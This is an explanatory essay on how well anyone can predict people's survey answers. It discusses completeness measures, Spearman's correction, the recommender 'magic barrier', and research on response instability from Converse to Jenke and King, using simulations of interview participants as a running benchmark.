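Economists use a measure of this kind, called completeness, to judge theories of behaviour. Fudenberg and colleagues set it out in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), where they distinguish two reasons why a theory makes errors. It may use the available information badly, or the information may not allow a better prediction. An earlier paper, *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017), contrasts stock prices with the movements of planets. Past prices and returns are only a small part of what moves a stock, so a theory based on them could predict poorly and still be close to the best possible with that information.

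*Theory as data compression* (2026) gives the formula in terms of prediction errors. When the error is simply the share of wrong predictions, it is the same as

completeness = (accuracy of the theory − accuracy of a simple baseline) / (best achievable accuracy − accuracy of the baseline).

The combined simulations have a completeness of 67 percent if the most common answer is the baseline and retest agreement is the best achievable accuracy. But retest agreement is a poor substitute for the best achievable accuracy, for the reasons given above. If the best achievable accuracy were as high as 89.2 percent, completeness would be only 45 percent.

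The economists' definition also refers to the best predictions anyone could make from the information given, whereas the ceiling assumes complete knowledge of each person's answer probabilities, which a two-hour interview can't fully supply. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) recommends estimating the best achievable accuracy by training a flexible machine-learning program on the same data. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model can serve as that program, since it worked from the same interviews and surveys. If its accuracy of 75.2 percent is taken as the best achievable, the combined simulations have a completeness of 85 percent. The true figure may be lower, because a better program might extract more from the interviews.

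This comparison is somewhat unfair to the simulations, which had no other participants' answers to learn from. The same issue arises with economic theories. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) uses the name "fitted completeness" for the original measure, which scores a theory using the parameter values that best fit the data. It is harder for a theory to score well if its parameters are fixed in advance.

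So 92, 85, 67 and 45 percent can all describe the same 72.8 percent accuracy. The 85 percent figure suggests that a better method would gain little from the present interviews and surveys unless it greatly outperformed the fine-tuned model. The 67 and 45 percent figures leave more room for improvement, but that improvement may require information that the interviews and surveys don't contain.

### The limit on correlations

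The same problem arises when researchers report correlations instead of accuracy, and psychologists have a standard solution. They treat each person's answer as a steady part, which differs from person to person, plus noise that is unrelated from one occasion to the next. The reliability is the share of the variation among people's answers that comes from the steady part. The correlation between two rounds of answers equals the reliability, because both rounds contain noise. A perfect prediction of the steady part contains no noise, so its correlation with one round of answers is the square root of the reliability, which is higher.

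On survey questions whose options have a natural order, such as "always wrong" to "not wrong at all", Park and colleagues' participants had a retest correlation of 0.76. A noise-free predictor could therefore reach √0.76, or about 0.87. Spearman's correction, named after the psychologist Charles Spearman, uses this limit to estimate how well predictions would correlate with the steady part alone:

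corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the answers × reliability of the predictions).

The combined simulations' predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the participants' answers. Correcting for noise in both gives 0.64 / √(0.76 × 0.98), or about 0.74, where 0.76 is the participants' retest correlation and 0.98 is the approximate reliability of the predictions when the researchers ran the model again. Nearly all of the correction is for noise in the participants' answers. Dividing 0.64 by 0.76 would give 0.84, which is too high because it corrects for that noise twice.

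The correction relies on the same assumptions as before. If memory raised the retest correlation, the true reliability is lower and the correction should be larger. The two-week correlations exceeded the estimates from the longer panels by 0.08 on average, and lowering 0.76 by that amount would raise the corrected figure to about 0.78. But if a participant's mood affected both the interview and the first answers, it would inflate the observed 0.64, and the correction would magnify the error.

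The limit is most useful for checking whether people's inconsistency can explain a poor result. The table applies it to correlations across people for the simulations built from interviews alone.

| Outcome | Simulation | Participants' retest | Limit for a noise-free predictor | Simulation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions with ordered options | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Yes-or-no survey questions | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
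| Survey questions that call for a number | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Big Five personality scores | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Choices in the money games | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.19 |

Participants were inconsistent in the money games, with a retest correlation of only 0.44. Predictions could still have reached a correlation of 0.66 with their choices, but the simulations reached only 0.11. Even after correcting for participants' inconsistency, the simulations barely distinguished generous participants from selfish ones, so inconsistency explains little of the failure.

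Average errors in the games lead to the same conclusion. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' choices in the two rounds differed by 0.21 on average. If their choices are independent draws, the best guess about each person has an average error between 0.105 and 0.21. The lower limit is half of 0.21 because two choices can't be further apart than the sum of their distances from the guess. The simulations had average errors between 0.27 and 0.29, and predicting the average choice for everyone had an error of 0.28.

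Spearman's correction has no equivalent for accuracy. The correlation between two rounds determines the highest correlation a noise-free predictor could reach, but agreement between two rounds gives only a range for its highest possible accuracy, as the two imaginary populations show.

### The magic barrier

Designers of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, faced this problem long before anyone simulated survey respondents. They usually test a system by withholding some of users' ratings and checking how well it predicts them. But users don't always give the same film the same rating. *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009) examined the noise in users' ratings. *Rate it again*, which the three presented with Nava Tintarev at that year's ACM conference on recommender systems, proposed asking users to rate items a second time and using the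 new ratings to reduce the noise before making predictions.

The lowest error any system could achieve became known as the magic barrier. In *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, Said and colleagues (2012) defined it as the expected squared error of the best possible algorithm and tried to estimate it with users of a commercial film-recommendation site.

If a user's ratings are independent draws from one distribution, whatever its shape, their average squared retest error is twice the barrier, the lowest average squared error that any prediction can achieve. For example, suppose a user gives a film three stars half the time and four stars the other half. The best prediction is 3.5, which is always wrong by half a star, for a squared error of 0.25. Two of the user's own ratings are the same half the time and one star apart the other half, for an average squared difference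 of 0.5. A system that predicts a user's ratings only as well as the user repeats them could therefore, in principle, still halve its squared error.

Later researchers have used the idea to detect noisy ratings and remove or correct them, according to *Understand your Users, An Ensemble Learning Framework for Natural Noise Filtering* (2025). But the barrier itself is uncertain. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) compared three recommender systems on repeated ratings of the same items by the same users. One system made the best possible predictions, yet chance variation in the ratings could change its rank and even put it last. Systems close to the barrier can't be ranked reliably from a single round of ratings.

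With a thousand participants and 150 questions, such luck largely averages out, so Park and colleagues could measure a difference of 2.5 points between two methods to within a few tenths of a point. But it doesn't average out for one person. If two simulations of the same woman differ by three correct answers out of 150, the lower-scoring one could easily have scored higher if she had filled in the questionnaire on another day.

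## Missing opinions or noisy measurement

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether people whose answers change between interviews have no opinions or have opinions that single survey questions measure badly.

### Converse's firm group and random group

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) used a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Converse had no repeated interviews with members of Congress, but he estimated from voting records that about 18 in 20 of them would have taken the same side twice. Ordinary voters were far more consistent about which party they identified with than about any of the policies.

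Converse doubted that people had changed their minds, because their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If opinions had been gradually changing, the 1958 answers should have predicted better. He argued that the only plausible model that fitted this pattern was one in which some people have a firm opinion and always give the same answer, and everyone else answers at random. The only simple alternative was that some people deliberately changed sides at every interview, which he dismissed as nonsensical.

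Converse tested the model on the question he thought most likely to fit it, which was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private businessmen. Few voters had thought about this, and little had happened in those years to change the minds of those who had. Under the model, anyone who changed sides between the first two interviews was answering at random, so the second and third answers of these people should be uncorrelated. The correlation was 0.004. The people who stayed on one side should be a mixture of those with firm opinions and random answerers who happened to repeat themselves. The model predicted a correlation of 0.47 for this group, and it was 0.49. Converse concluded that fewer than a fifth of Americans had a real opinion on the question.

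The other questions fitted less well, which Converse attributed to a small number of people who really had changed their minds. To check whether bad questions were making answers unstable, he picked out people who had brought up a subject, such as race, without prompting elsewhere in their interviews. Their answers to the standard questions on that subject were much more stable, almost as stable as party identification. So the questions seemed to work for people who cared about the subject.

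### What the switchers show

The zero correlation would also appear if every switcher had an opinion. Suppose a woman has a probability p of saying yes each time, whatever she said before. Her probability of saying yes and then no is p(1 − p), the same as her probability of saying no and then yes. This is true of everyone, so the switchers who ended on no lean towards yes just as much, on average, as those who ended on yes, and both groups are equally likely to say yes the third time.

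For example, if half the population says yes 90 percent of the time and the other half says no 90 percent of the time, everybody has a clear leaning. Yet 18 percent of people switch answers between the first two interviews. In the third, those who switched are as likely to return to their first answer as to repeat their second, so their second and third answers are uncorrelated.

Converse's other clue has the same weakness. If each person's probability of giving each answer is fixed, answers from four years ago predict today's exactly as well as answers from two years ago, whatever those probabilities are. The pattern is evidence against gradual changes of opinion, but it doesn't show that people whose answers vary have no opinion. More recent data also suggest that lasting change is limited. Kiley and Vaisey, in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared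 two models on 183 questions from the General Social Survey's panels of 2006 to 2014. The results were mixed, but the model in which people's dispositions settle early in life fitted better than the one in which people keep updating their beliefs.

The close match between Converse's prediction and the correlation among people who stayed on one side is also uninformative when opinion is evenly divided. Jenke and King found an average response instability of 23 percent. On a yes-or-no question, the two kinds of population that mark the ends of the range for the ceiling could both produce that figure. In one, 46 percent of people answer as if tossing a coin, and the rest have firm answers, half of them yes and half no. In the other, everyone gives a usual answer about 86.7 percent of the time, and half of the usual answers are yes.

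A person who answers yes with probability p gives mixed answers in three askings with probability 3p(1 − p), which is 1.5 times her probability of switching between two askings. In both populations, therefore, 1.5 × 23 = 34.5 percent of people give mixed answers. Since opinion is evenly divided, each of the six mixed sequences (yes-yes-no, yes-no-yes and so on) has a share of 5.75 percent in both populations, so the third asking adds no information to the first two.

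Asking a question a fourth time helps distinguish someone who answers as if tossing a coin from someone who wavers a little. The probability of a two-two split in the answers is 6p²(1 − p)², which is 37.5 percent for the first person and 7.9 percent for the second.

| Answers | Some people toss coins | Everyone wavers a little |
|---|---|---|
| Three askings, all the same | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Three askings, two against one | 34.5% | 34.5% |
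| Four askings, all the same | 59.8% | 56.6% |
| Four askings, three against one | 23.0% | 35.4% |
| Four askings, two against two | 17.3% | 7.9% |

Opinion on Converse's question may not have been evenly divided, in which case his third round provided some information. Four rounds are safer, and Jennifer Hill and Hanspeter Kriesi published analyses of four-round panels in 2001. *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) cites these analyses as evidence that the opinions themselves were unstable, and against measurement error.

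Asking the same question repeatedly cannot distinguish someone with no opinion from someone who is exactly torn, since both say yes half the time. Converse thought it absurd that one question could leave some people certain and all the rest perfectly balanced. He also suggested that if the interviewer made the proposal slightly more attractive, people who were torn would lean towards yes, while people without an opinion would keep answering at random.

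Repeated asking can also change the answers. *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) found convincing evidence that taking part once alters later answers to at least some of the survey's questions. A woman who has never thought about private electric companies may start to after an interviewer asks her about them. Her answer probabilities are then no longer fixed, and each additional round may change them again.

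### Averaging several questions

Christopher Achen replied to Converse in 1975 that ambiguous questions could produce the same instability among people with real opinions. Someone asked whether housing should be left to private businessmen might think of building homes in one interview and of controlling rents in the next, and answer differently without having changed her mind. When Achen corrected statistically for this kind of error, opinions looked stable. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder made a similar case with a simpler method, averaging each person's answers to many questions on a broad subject such as economic policy. The averages were stable over time, even though answers to single questions were not.

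Freeder and colleagues repeated the exercise with 25 economic questions that the American National Election Study had asked the same people in 1992 and 1996. They divided the people into fifths by political knowledge. In the middle fifth, the correlation between 1992 and 1996 answers averaged 0.38 for single questions and was 0.70 for all 25 combined. The corresponding figures were 0.22 and 0.52 in the least knowledgeable fifth, and 0.49 and 0.86 in the most knowledgeable.

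Averaging works because errors on different questions partly cancel out, while a general leaning shifts all the answers in the same direction. Suppose half the population gives the left-wing answer to any economic question 70 percent of the time, and the other half gives it 30 percent of the time. On a single question, the correlation between people's answers in two interviews is only 0.16. Over 25 questions, the first half averages 17.5 left-wing answers and the second half averages 7.5, and chance typically moves a person's total by two or three. The correlation between the totals from two interviews is therefore much higher, at 0.83.

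Nobody in this population has a settled answer to any of the questions. Even someone who knew a person's leaning exactly would predict any one answer correctly only 70 percent of the time, as with the woman asked about the death penalty. So a stable average is good evidence that people have general positions, but it doesn't show that they have an opinion on each question. Someone might consistently want the government to do more for the poor and still have no view on who should own the power stations.

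The same example shows why averaging can't settle the dispute with Converse. As Freeder and colleagues point out, averaging reduces random variation from any source. It would work equally well whether people misread the questions or made up their answers on the spot with a slight bias to the left. Calling everything that averaging removes "measurement error" assumes that people had opinions to measure, which is the point in dispute.

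A simulation's success therefore depends on what it is predicting. A simulation that identified everyone's general leaning would predict the 25-question totals well but the single answers poorly, and better information about that leaning would not improve its predictions of single answers.

### Answers drawn from conflicting thoughts

Zaller and Feldman's explanation lies between the two sides. They think people have real thoughts about most issues, but that these thoughts conflict, so the answer depends on which of them come to mind. Wikisum's *Zaller and Feldman*, a set of graduate students' notes on their 1992 paper, lists three assumptions:

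- Most people have considerations on both sides of most issues.
- They answer by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment.
- Which considerations come to mind is partly chance, but recent thoughts are more likely to do so.

If a single consideration decides each answer, someone with 80 percent of her considerations in favour of a policy will say she favours it 80 percent of the time. If she instead draws three at random and goes with the majority, she will say so about 90 percent of the time, and with five, about 94 percent. The theory therefore predicts that people answer more consistently when they think for longer or follow politics more closely, because they draw on more considerations. It also predicts that an earlier question or a recent news story can change an answer by bringing certain thoughts to mind.

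To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman asked people to say aloud what they thought about a question, either before or just after answering it, and counted the thoughts on each side. According to the notes, they confirmed 16 of their 17 predictions. Reported thoughts are imperfect evidence, since people who have just answered may produce reasons to justify their answer. But we wouldn't expect someone who had no thoughts about an issue and answered at random to report thoughts on both sides.

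On this account, a long interview could show which considerations a woman has and roughly how they balance, but not which ones will occur to her when she next answers a survey, unless the interview has just reminded her of them.

Zaller later reassessed the larger theory of public opinion he had built on this model. He still considered the sampling model sound, but thought he had paid too little attention to opinions that political leaders can't easily shape. Citizens may be unable to express some of these opinions in a survey. If so, an inconsistent or confused answer may hide a real opinion that the question gave the respondent no good way to state.

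### Knowing what goes with what

Freeder and colleagues looked for a way to tell whether people answer inconsistently because they lack opinions or because the questions are ambiguous. They reasoned that ambiguous questions should make everyone inconsistent to a similar degree, while missing opinions should make some people much more inconsistent than others. Earlier researchers had compared people who knew a lot about politics with people who knew little, and had often found only small differences in consistency. Freeder and colleagues thought general knowledge was the wrong thing to measure, so they asked whether people knew which positions belong together politically, which Converse had called knowing "what goes with what".

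Their data came from American and British panels that asked people where they and the parties or candidates stood on issues. A person counted as knowing the sides on an issue if she placed the left-wing party or candidate to the left of the other one in both rounds. In the 1972 to 1976 panel, for instance, the four issues were higher taxes on the rich, guaranteed jobs, government health insurance and aid to minorities. The researchers averaged each person's answers to the four questions in each round and correlated the averages between rounds.

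Across six such comparisons, the correlation averaged 0.34 among people who placed the sides correctly on none of the four issues, and 0.82 among those who did so on all four. Averaging over more questions barely raised the correlation for people who knew none of the sides, although it should have if noise was hiding a stable general position. The same person was also about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue when she knew where the parties stood on it, so the result isn't just a difference between careful and careless respondents.

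Averaging four questions is slightly unfair to people who don't think along party lines. Suppose a woman firmly supports taxing the rich and firmly opposes guaranteed jobs. Her average falls near the middle, along with those of many others with mixed views, so a little noise can change her rank among them. But people who knew the sides were also more consistent on each individual question that Freeder and colleagues examined, and averaging can't explain that.

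Freeder and colleagues found that even among people who knew the parties' positions, answers were stable mainly if people agreed with their own party. On most issues, those who had disagreed with it in the first round gave very unstable answers, although they presumably understood the question. Freeder and colleagues offer this as a reply to the objection that people who don't follow an issue may have opinions on it but find the question harder to understand.

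Part of that difference would arise even if everyone had a fixed opinion. Suppose 100 people know where their party stands, 85 agree with it and 15 don't, and each picks the wrong option 10 percent of the time. In the first round, about 22 would seem to disagree with their party, but eight or nine of those would actually agree with it and have picked the wrong option. On average, 59 percent of the 22 would disagree again in the second round, while 88 percent of those who seemed to agree would agree again. The instability of the people who disagree is therefore weaker evidence of missing opinions than it looks.

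Freeder and colleagues estimate that between 20 and 40 percent of Americans have stable views on many policy issues. The upper end would be 50 percent without their finding about disagreement, which is the weaker part of their evidence. They don't claim that knowing the parties' positions makes opinions stable. Some people may learn where the parties stand because they care about an issue, and others may learn their party's position and adopt it. In the second case, a simulation could predict a woman's answers from her party and whether she knows its position.

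### Which questions people answer consistently

Converse found that people were most consistent on policies affecting groups they could easily picture, such as racial desegregation, and almost as consistent on guaranteed jobs. They were less consistent on foreign aid, and least of all on private enterprise in housing and power. Freeder and colleagues similarly found that even people who didn't know the parties' positions had moderately stable views on abortion and on busing children to desegregate schools.

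The General Social Survey's panels cover a wider range of subjects. In *Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey*, Hout and Hastings examined 293 questions. Of these, 62 had a reliability above 0.85, 71 were between 0.70 and 0.85, and the other 160, more than half, were lower. Duane Alwin found that reliability averaged about 0.85 for the survey's factual questions and 0.66 for the rest.

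Missing opinions can't explain inconsistent answers about facts, because a person has a birthplace and a number of siblings whether or not she reports them correctly. The reliability of 0.85 for factual questions gives a rough idea of how much inconsistency comes from misreading, misremembering and careless clicking, although some facts, such as hours worked, may also change between rounds. If these were the only problems with attitude questions, their reliability should be about the same. It is lower, so there must be another source of inconsistency, which could be missing opinions, conflicting thoughts or vaguer wording.

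Vague wording can't be the whole explanation, since people answer questions about their religious beliefs as reliably as questions about facts. Attitudes to gender and the family were much less reliable in the same panels. Zaller and Feldman's explanation fits these attitudes better than Converse's, which fits poorly because nearly everyone has experience of families and few people can have no thoughts about them. Someone who admires her working mother but also remembers coming home to an empty house has reasons to answer either way, and could easily answer differently from one interview to the next.

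## Random choice and preferences formed while answering

Jenke and King found the average instability of 23 percent by asking the same question twice in one survey, usually minutes apart, so people had little time to change their minds or drop out. They conclude that people choose partly at random even when they have a preference, and that neither a lack of opinions nor bad questions cause most of the inconsistency.

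### The same question a few minutes later

Most of their 59 surveys asked people to choose between two imaginary candidates for office. In an example from Jenke and King, a table compares the candidates on 13 attributes, including age, party, position on abortion and years in office. The same pair appeared again a few questions later, usually in reverse order.

The average of 23 percent is close to the figure from the earliest panel that Jenke and King could use. That 1948 study in Elmira, New York, asked people about their vote twice, a month apart, and between 11 and 33 percent changed their answers, depending on what the people who dropped out would have said.

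People don't seem to have remembered their first answers. According to the paper's *Supplementary Appendix* (Jenke and King, 2026), one survey asked 106 people whether they had seen the candidates before. Those who said they had were no better at recalling their earlier choice than those who said they hadn't.

Instability varied widely by question. In a survey of 3,521 people, hardly anyone changed their answer about their own gender, while 26 percent changed their choice between two candidates. Answers were least stable on a seven-point scale from much tougher environmental regulation of business to less regulation, where 53 percent chose a different point the second time. Jenke and King attribute the difference to complexity, because people were less consistent on questions that took longer to answer.

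The rate at which answers would change by chance depends on the number of options. People answering a two-option question by coin toss would change their answer half the time, so a 53 percent rate of change would be slightly worse than chance. People choosing at random on a seven-point scale would change their answer 86 percent of the time. Someone whose view lies halfway between points 4 and 5 might also change her answer half the time, even if her view stayed the same.

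For any one question, people who answered very quickly were the least consistent. Instability was about 50 percent among those who spent two seconds on a pair of candidates, which is too little time to read the table. It fell steeply as people took longer and levelled off at about 22 percent after ten seconds. When Jenke and King randomly assigned time limits, instability fell from about 50 percent with a two-second limit to 26 percent with a six-second limit, so haste causes inconsistency.

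Instability might fall below 22 percent if people had more time. People who choose to spend a minute on a question may do so because they find it hard, which would hide any benefit of the extra time. Jenke and King also ran three surveys that varied the time between 10 and 40 seconds. Instability fell noticeably with more time in the first survey, but not reliably in the other two. Jenke and King left all three out of their main analysis.

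### Better wording and matched priming

If badly written questions caused the inconsistency, better ones should reduce it. Jenke and King compared the old wording of four American National Election Study questions with an improved version from 2008. One improvement replaced an unlabelled seven-point scale on defence spending with a choice between more, less and about the same, followed by a question about how much. Inconsistency rose slightly for two of the questions and fell by slightly more for the other two, but all four differences could have been due to chance.

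But each test had only 106 to 120 people, split between the two wordings. If about a quarter of people change their answers, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 16 percentage points between groups of that size. The tests therefore can't rule out that better wording reduces the share who change their answers from, say, 25 to 15 percent.

Jenke and King also tested Zaller and Feldman's idea that people's answers change because different thoughts come to mind. They asked each question twice and, just before each time, showed some people the same material, such as a suggestion that voters should prefer candidates of a certain age. This should have made people more consistent by bringing the same thoughts to mind both times. None of the five kinds of material made a noticeable difference.

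However, the material affected people differently the second time. The suggestion about age shifted choices by 11 percentage points the first time and hardly at all the second. A similar suggestion about gender had no detectable effect the first time but shifted choices by 11 points the second. The test evidently didn't prompt the same thoughts both times, so it is weak evidence against Zaller and Feldman.

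One of Jenke and King's other experiments fits Zaller and Feldman's explanation quite well. They used webcams to record where 609 people looked while reading about the same two candidates twice. To measure camera error, they also filmed one person's face and ran the eye tracking on that recording twice. They estimate that at least 60 percent of the difference in where people looked between the first and second readings was real. People whose eye movements differed more between readings were also more likely to change their answers. Someone who notices a candidate's party the first time and his position on abortion the second time has different reasons in mind when answering the same question.

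People who said they had been very preoccupied before the survey, for instance by worries about money or health, were 13 percentage points more inconsistent than those who were not preoccupied at all. Even that last group changed 21 percent of their answers.

### Three rules for choosing

Jenke and King describe a respondent who isn't sure which of two candidates is better for her. Call the candidates A and B, and let π be the probability, in her opinion, that A is better. She could choose between them in three ways:

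- She always takes the candidate she believes is more likely to be better. She picks A whenever π is above 0.5, so her answer never changes while her belief stays the same.
- Some passing influence adds noise to her belief each time, and she picks A whenever π plus the noise is above 0.5. Economists call this a random utility model.
- She picks each candidate as often as she believes that candidate is better. If π is 0.75, she picks A three times out of four. Psychologists call this probability matching.

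Under the second and third rules, she has some probability p of choosing A on each occasion, so her expected instability is 2p(1 − p). The table shows how this instability depends on her belief. The values for the second rule are calculated with noise that is equally likely to take any value between −0.3 and 0.3.

| Belief that A is better | Always take the likelier | Add noise to the belief | Probability matching |
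|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 44% | 48% |
| 75% | 0% | 15% | 38% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 18% |

With noise of this size, someone who is 90 percent sure never changes her answer, but she would change it nearly a fifth of the time if she matched probabilities. Jenke and King point out that the last two columns would be identical if the noise ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. Repeated answers alone therefore can't show which rule people follow.

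Probability matching is a poor strategy. If A has a 75 percent chance of being the better candidate, a voter who always votes for A chooses the better candidate 75 percent of the time. A voter who matches, voting for A only 75 percent of the time, does so 62.5 percent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Yet Jenke and King cite many experiments in which people match probabilities, as do pigeons, fish and bees. They suggest asking an audience how they would vote in ten elections if A had a 70 percent chance of being better in each. Usually only a few people say they would vote for A every time.

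They also argue that noise can't be the whole explanation, because it should rarely change an answer when one option is much better than the other. In a survey of 506 people, about 20 percent changed their answers even when the candidates had none of six attributes in common. But candidates who differ on all six attributes can still be evenly matched, since a voter might prefer one candidate's party and education and the other's age and character.

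### Voters who knew the odds

Jenke and King tried to remove uncertainty about the candidates by telling people the odds. In the first of eight studies, 215 people voted for four offices, knowing only that for each office candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and candidate B had a one in four chance. Voting for A every time gives the best chance of getting the better candidate for each office, but 45 percent of people split their votes between A and B.

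In each of the eight studies, between 45 and 66 percent of people chose inconsistently, and the average was 50.5 percent. Misunderstanding the odds doesn't fully explain this, since two of the studies tested people's understanding first and corrected mistakes.

The results from the four-office elections are roughly what probability matching predicts. Someone who matches would vote for the same candidate all four times with probability 0.75⁴ + 0.25⁴, or 32 percent, so if everyone matched, 68 percent would split their votes.

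However, dividing votes between candidates is different from changing an answer. A woman might deliberately vote for A three times and B once, and do the same if given the ballot again a week later, so her response instability would be zero. If the same two people are running for all four offices, she may have a good reason to divide her votes. A could turn out to be the worse choice for every office, and giving B one guarantees that at least one goes to the better candidate. According to Jenke and King, five of the eight studies used elections of this kind.

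A sixth study gave people ten votes to divide between two candidates they had already seen. A seven-to-three split may simply express a mild preference, and a person could repeat that split exactly. The appendix also describes this question without mentioning odds, so the study doesn't seem to have fixed people's beliefs.

Only the last two studies asked people to make the same kind of choice twice with other questions in between. The first time, candidate A had a 60 percent chance of being the better one in one study and a 90 percent chance in the other. The second time, the odds were reversed, so a consistent person had to switch from A to B. Probability matching predicts that 48 percent of people would be inconsistent in the study with 60 percent odds and 18 percent in the study with 90 percent odds. The second prediction is much too low, because at least 45 percent of people were inconsistent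 in each of the eight studies. Perhaps some people didn't notice that the odds had changed and chose the same candidate twice, which would count as inconsistency if the researchers expected people to follow the odds.

In the study with the highest figure, 66 percent, another group voted for the four offices after reading the usual table of attributes instead of the odds. This group was more consistent, perhaps because the table made them more than 75 percent sure which candidate was better. Alternatively, people who see only odds may think of their votes as bets and spread the risk, in which case their behaviour reveals little about how they answer ordinary survey questions.

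The eight studies are good evidence that many people don't always choose the option they know is more likely to be better, but much weaker evidence that this habit causes people to change their answers in ordinary surveys. A better test would be to give people the four-office ballot twice, some time apart, and count how often their vote for each office changed.

### Preferences that depend on how someone asks

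All three rules assume that one of the candidates is better for the respondent, and that she isn't sure which. But Jenke and King acknowledge that people can give the same answers whether they have lasting preferences or form judgements when they need them. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no preference ready to report, and form one using whatever method the question suggests.

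Slovic's best-known evidence comes from bets. Suppose one bet offers a 90 percent chance of winning $10 and another offers a 10 percent chance of winning $90, so each is worth $9 on average. Many people choose the first when asked which they would rather play, but many of the same people want more for the second when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated this pattern, called a preference reversal, in 1971. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit it, but found it again in 1979. One explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amount of money, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning it.

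Preference reversals are systematic. A woman could choose the safer of two bets every time, yet put a higher price on the other bet every time. Her retest agreement would be perfect on both questions, so repeating either one would not reveal the conflict. A simulation could learn to predict both answers, but one that inferred her choice from her prices would predict the wrong bet.

### A price for an unpleasant sound

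Preferences that people form on the spot can also be stable afterwards. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested this with an unpleasant, high-pitched sound in *"Coherent Arbitrariness"* (2003). They chose a sound because people have some idea of what many other things are worth from buying and selling them, but don't know a usual price for listening to an annoying noise.

Students first listened to the sound for 30 seconds. The researchers asked some of them whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and asked others the same question about 50 cents. Then all of them stated, several times, the lowest payment they would accept for listening to sounds of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. After each answer, a computer drew a price at random. If the price was at least as high as the student's demand, she heard the sound and received that price. Otherwise she got no sound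 and no money. Her demand affected whether she heard the sound but not how much she was paid, so she had no reason to exaggerate.

Students who had first considered 50 cents demanded about 60 cents on average, while those who had considered 10 cents demanded about 40. Both groups wanted more for longer sounds, and the difference between them persisted over repeated answers. The researchers called this coherent arbitrariness, because the students' overall price level depended on an irrelevant number but their prices for different lengths of sound made sense relative to one another.

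Suppose a student would find anything between 40 and 60 cents a reasonable payment for listening to 30 seconds of noise. If she first hears an offer of 10 cents, she settles on 40. She remembers that figure, so she asks for 40 cents again next time, and about twice as much for a sound twice as long. If she had first heard an offer of 50 cents, she would have settled on 60 and been just as consistent.

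Her retest agreement would be perfect in either case. But someone who knew everything about her before the experiment, except which offer she would hear, could do no better than guess 50 cents and be off by 10 cents. Once she has given her first price, the others are easy to predict. High retest agreement therefore doesn't show that a person had an answer before anyone first asked.

The offers of 10 and 50 cents may have worked as hints about a fair price. Another of the 2003 experiments avoided this problem by using the last two digits of students' social security numbers. The researchers asked students whether they would pay that many dollars for various products, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered about $16.

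The size of such effects is uncertain. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the sound experiment in 2014 and found a much weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. People rarely have reason to consider an arbitrary number before answering a question about religion or the family, so these experiments are better evidence that such effects can occur than of how often they occur in surveys.

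### Who should get the kidney?

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* reports two studies in which people chose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The analysis covered 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. Each session included 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, in a changing layout that made them hard to recognise.

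One of these pairs in the second study was controversial. The first patient would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependents and could work 10 hours a week. The second would gain 20 years, had one dependent and could work 30 hours a week, but had waited two years longer. About 63 percent of all choices favoured the first patient. On average, participants made their own more frequent choice 86 percent of the time. This figure was 86 and 88 percent for two other controversial pairs, and above 99 percent for pairs on which nearly everybody agreed.

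These percentages measure how often a person makes her usual choice, while Jenke and King's measure how often two answers from the same person differ, so they aren't directly comparable. On the three controversial pairs, people departed from their usual choice about 13 percent of the time. If everyone was equally inconsistent, two answers from the same person would differ about 23 percent of the time (2 × 0.87 × 0.13). If some people chose at random and the rest never varied, the figure would be about 13 percent. People were therefore at least as consistent about these patients as Jenke and King's respondents were about candidates.

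Accidental clicks explain little of this inconsistency. After each choice in the second study, people had to confirm which patient they were about to give the kidney to, and they went back less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds on one pair compared with 9.1 for their usual answers. This is compatible with Jenke and King's finding that hasty people are less consistent, because rushing makes mistakes more likely, but someone who isn't rushing spends the most time on choices she finds difficult.

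The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave each feature, such as years of life gained, and used these weights to score every patient. People were less consistent when the two patients' scores were closer. The second of Jenke and King's rules predicts this, because a little noise can reverse a close decision but not a clear one. A simulation given a woman's weights could therefore predict both her usual choice and how likely she was to choose differently.

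Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the design with more people in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). Several of the researchers had worked on the earlier studies, so this wasn't an independent replication. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed all the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. The results cover only these 404, who may have been more consistent than those who left. On average, they departed from their usual choice between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair.

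In the easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the most evenly balanced pairs, four features favoured each patient. The patients differed on all eight features in both kinds of pair, but people were much more consistent in the easiest pairs. This supports the objection to Jenke and King's test with candidates who had nothing in common, since those candidates may also have been evenly balanced.

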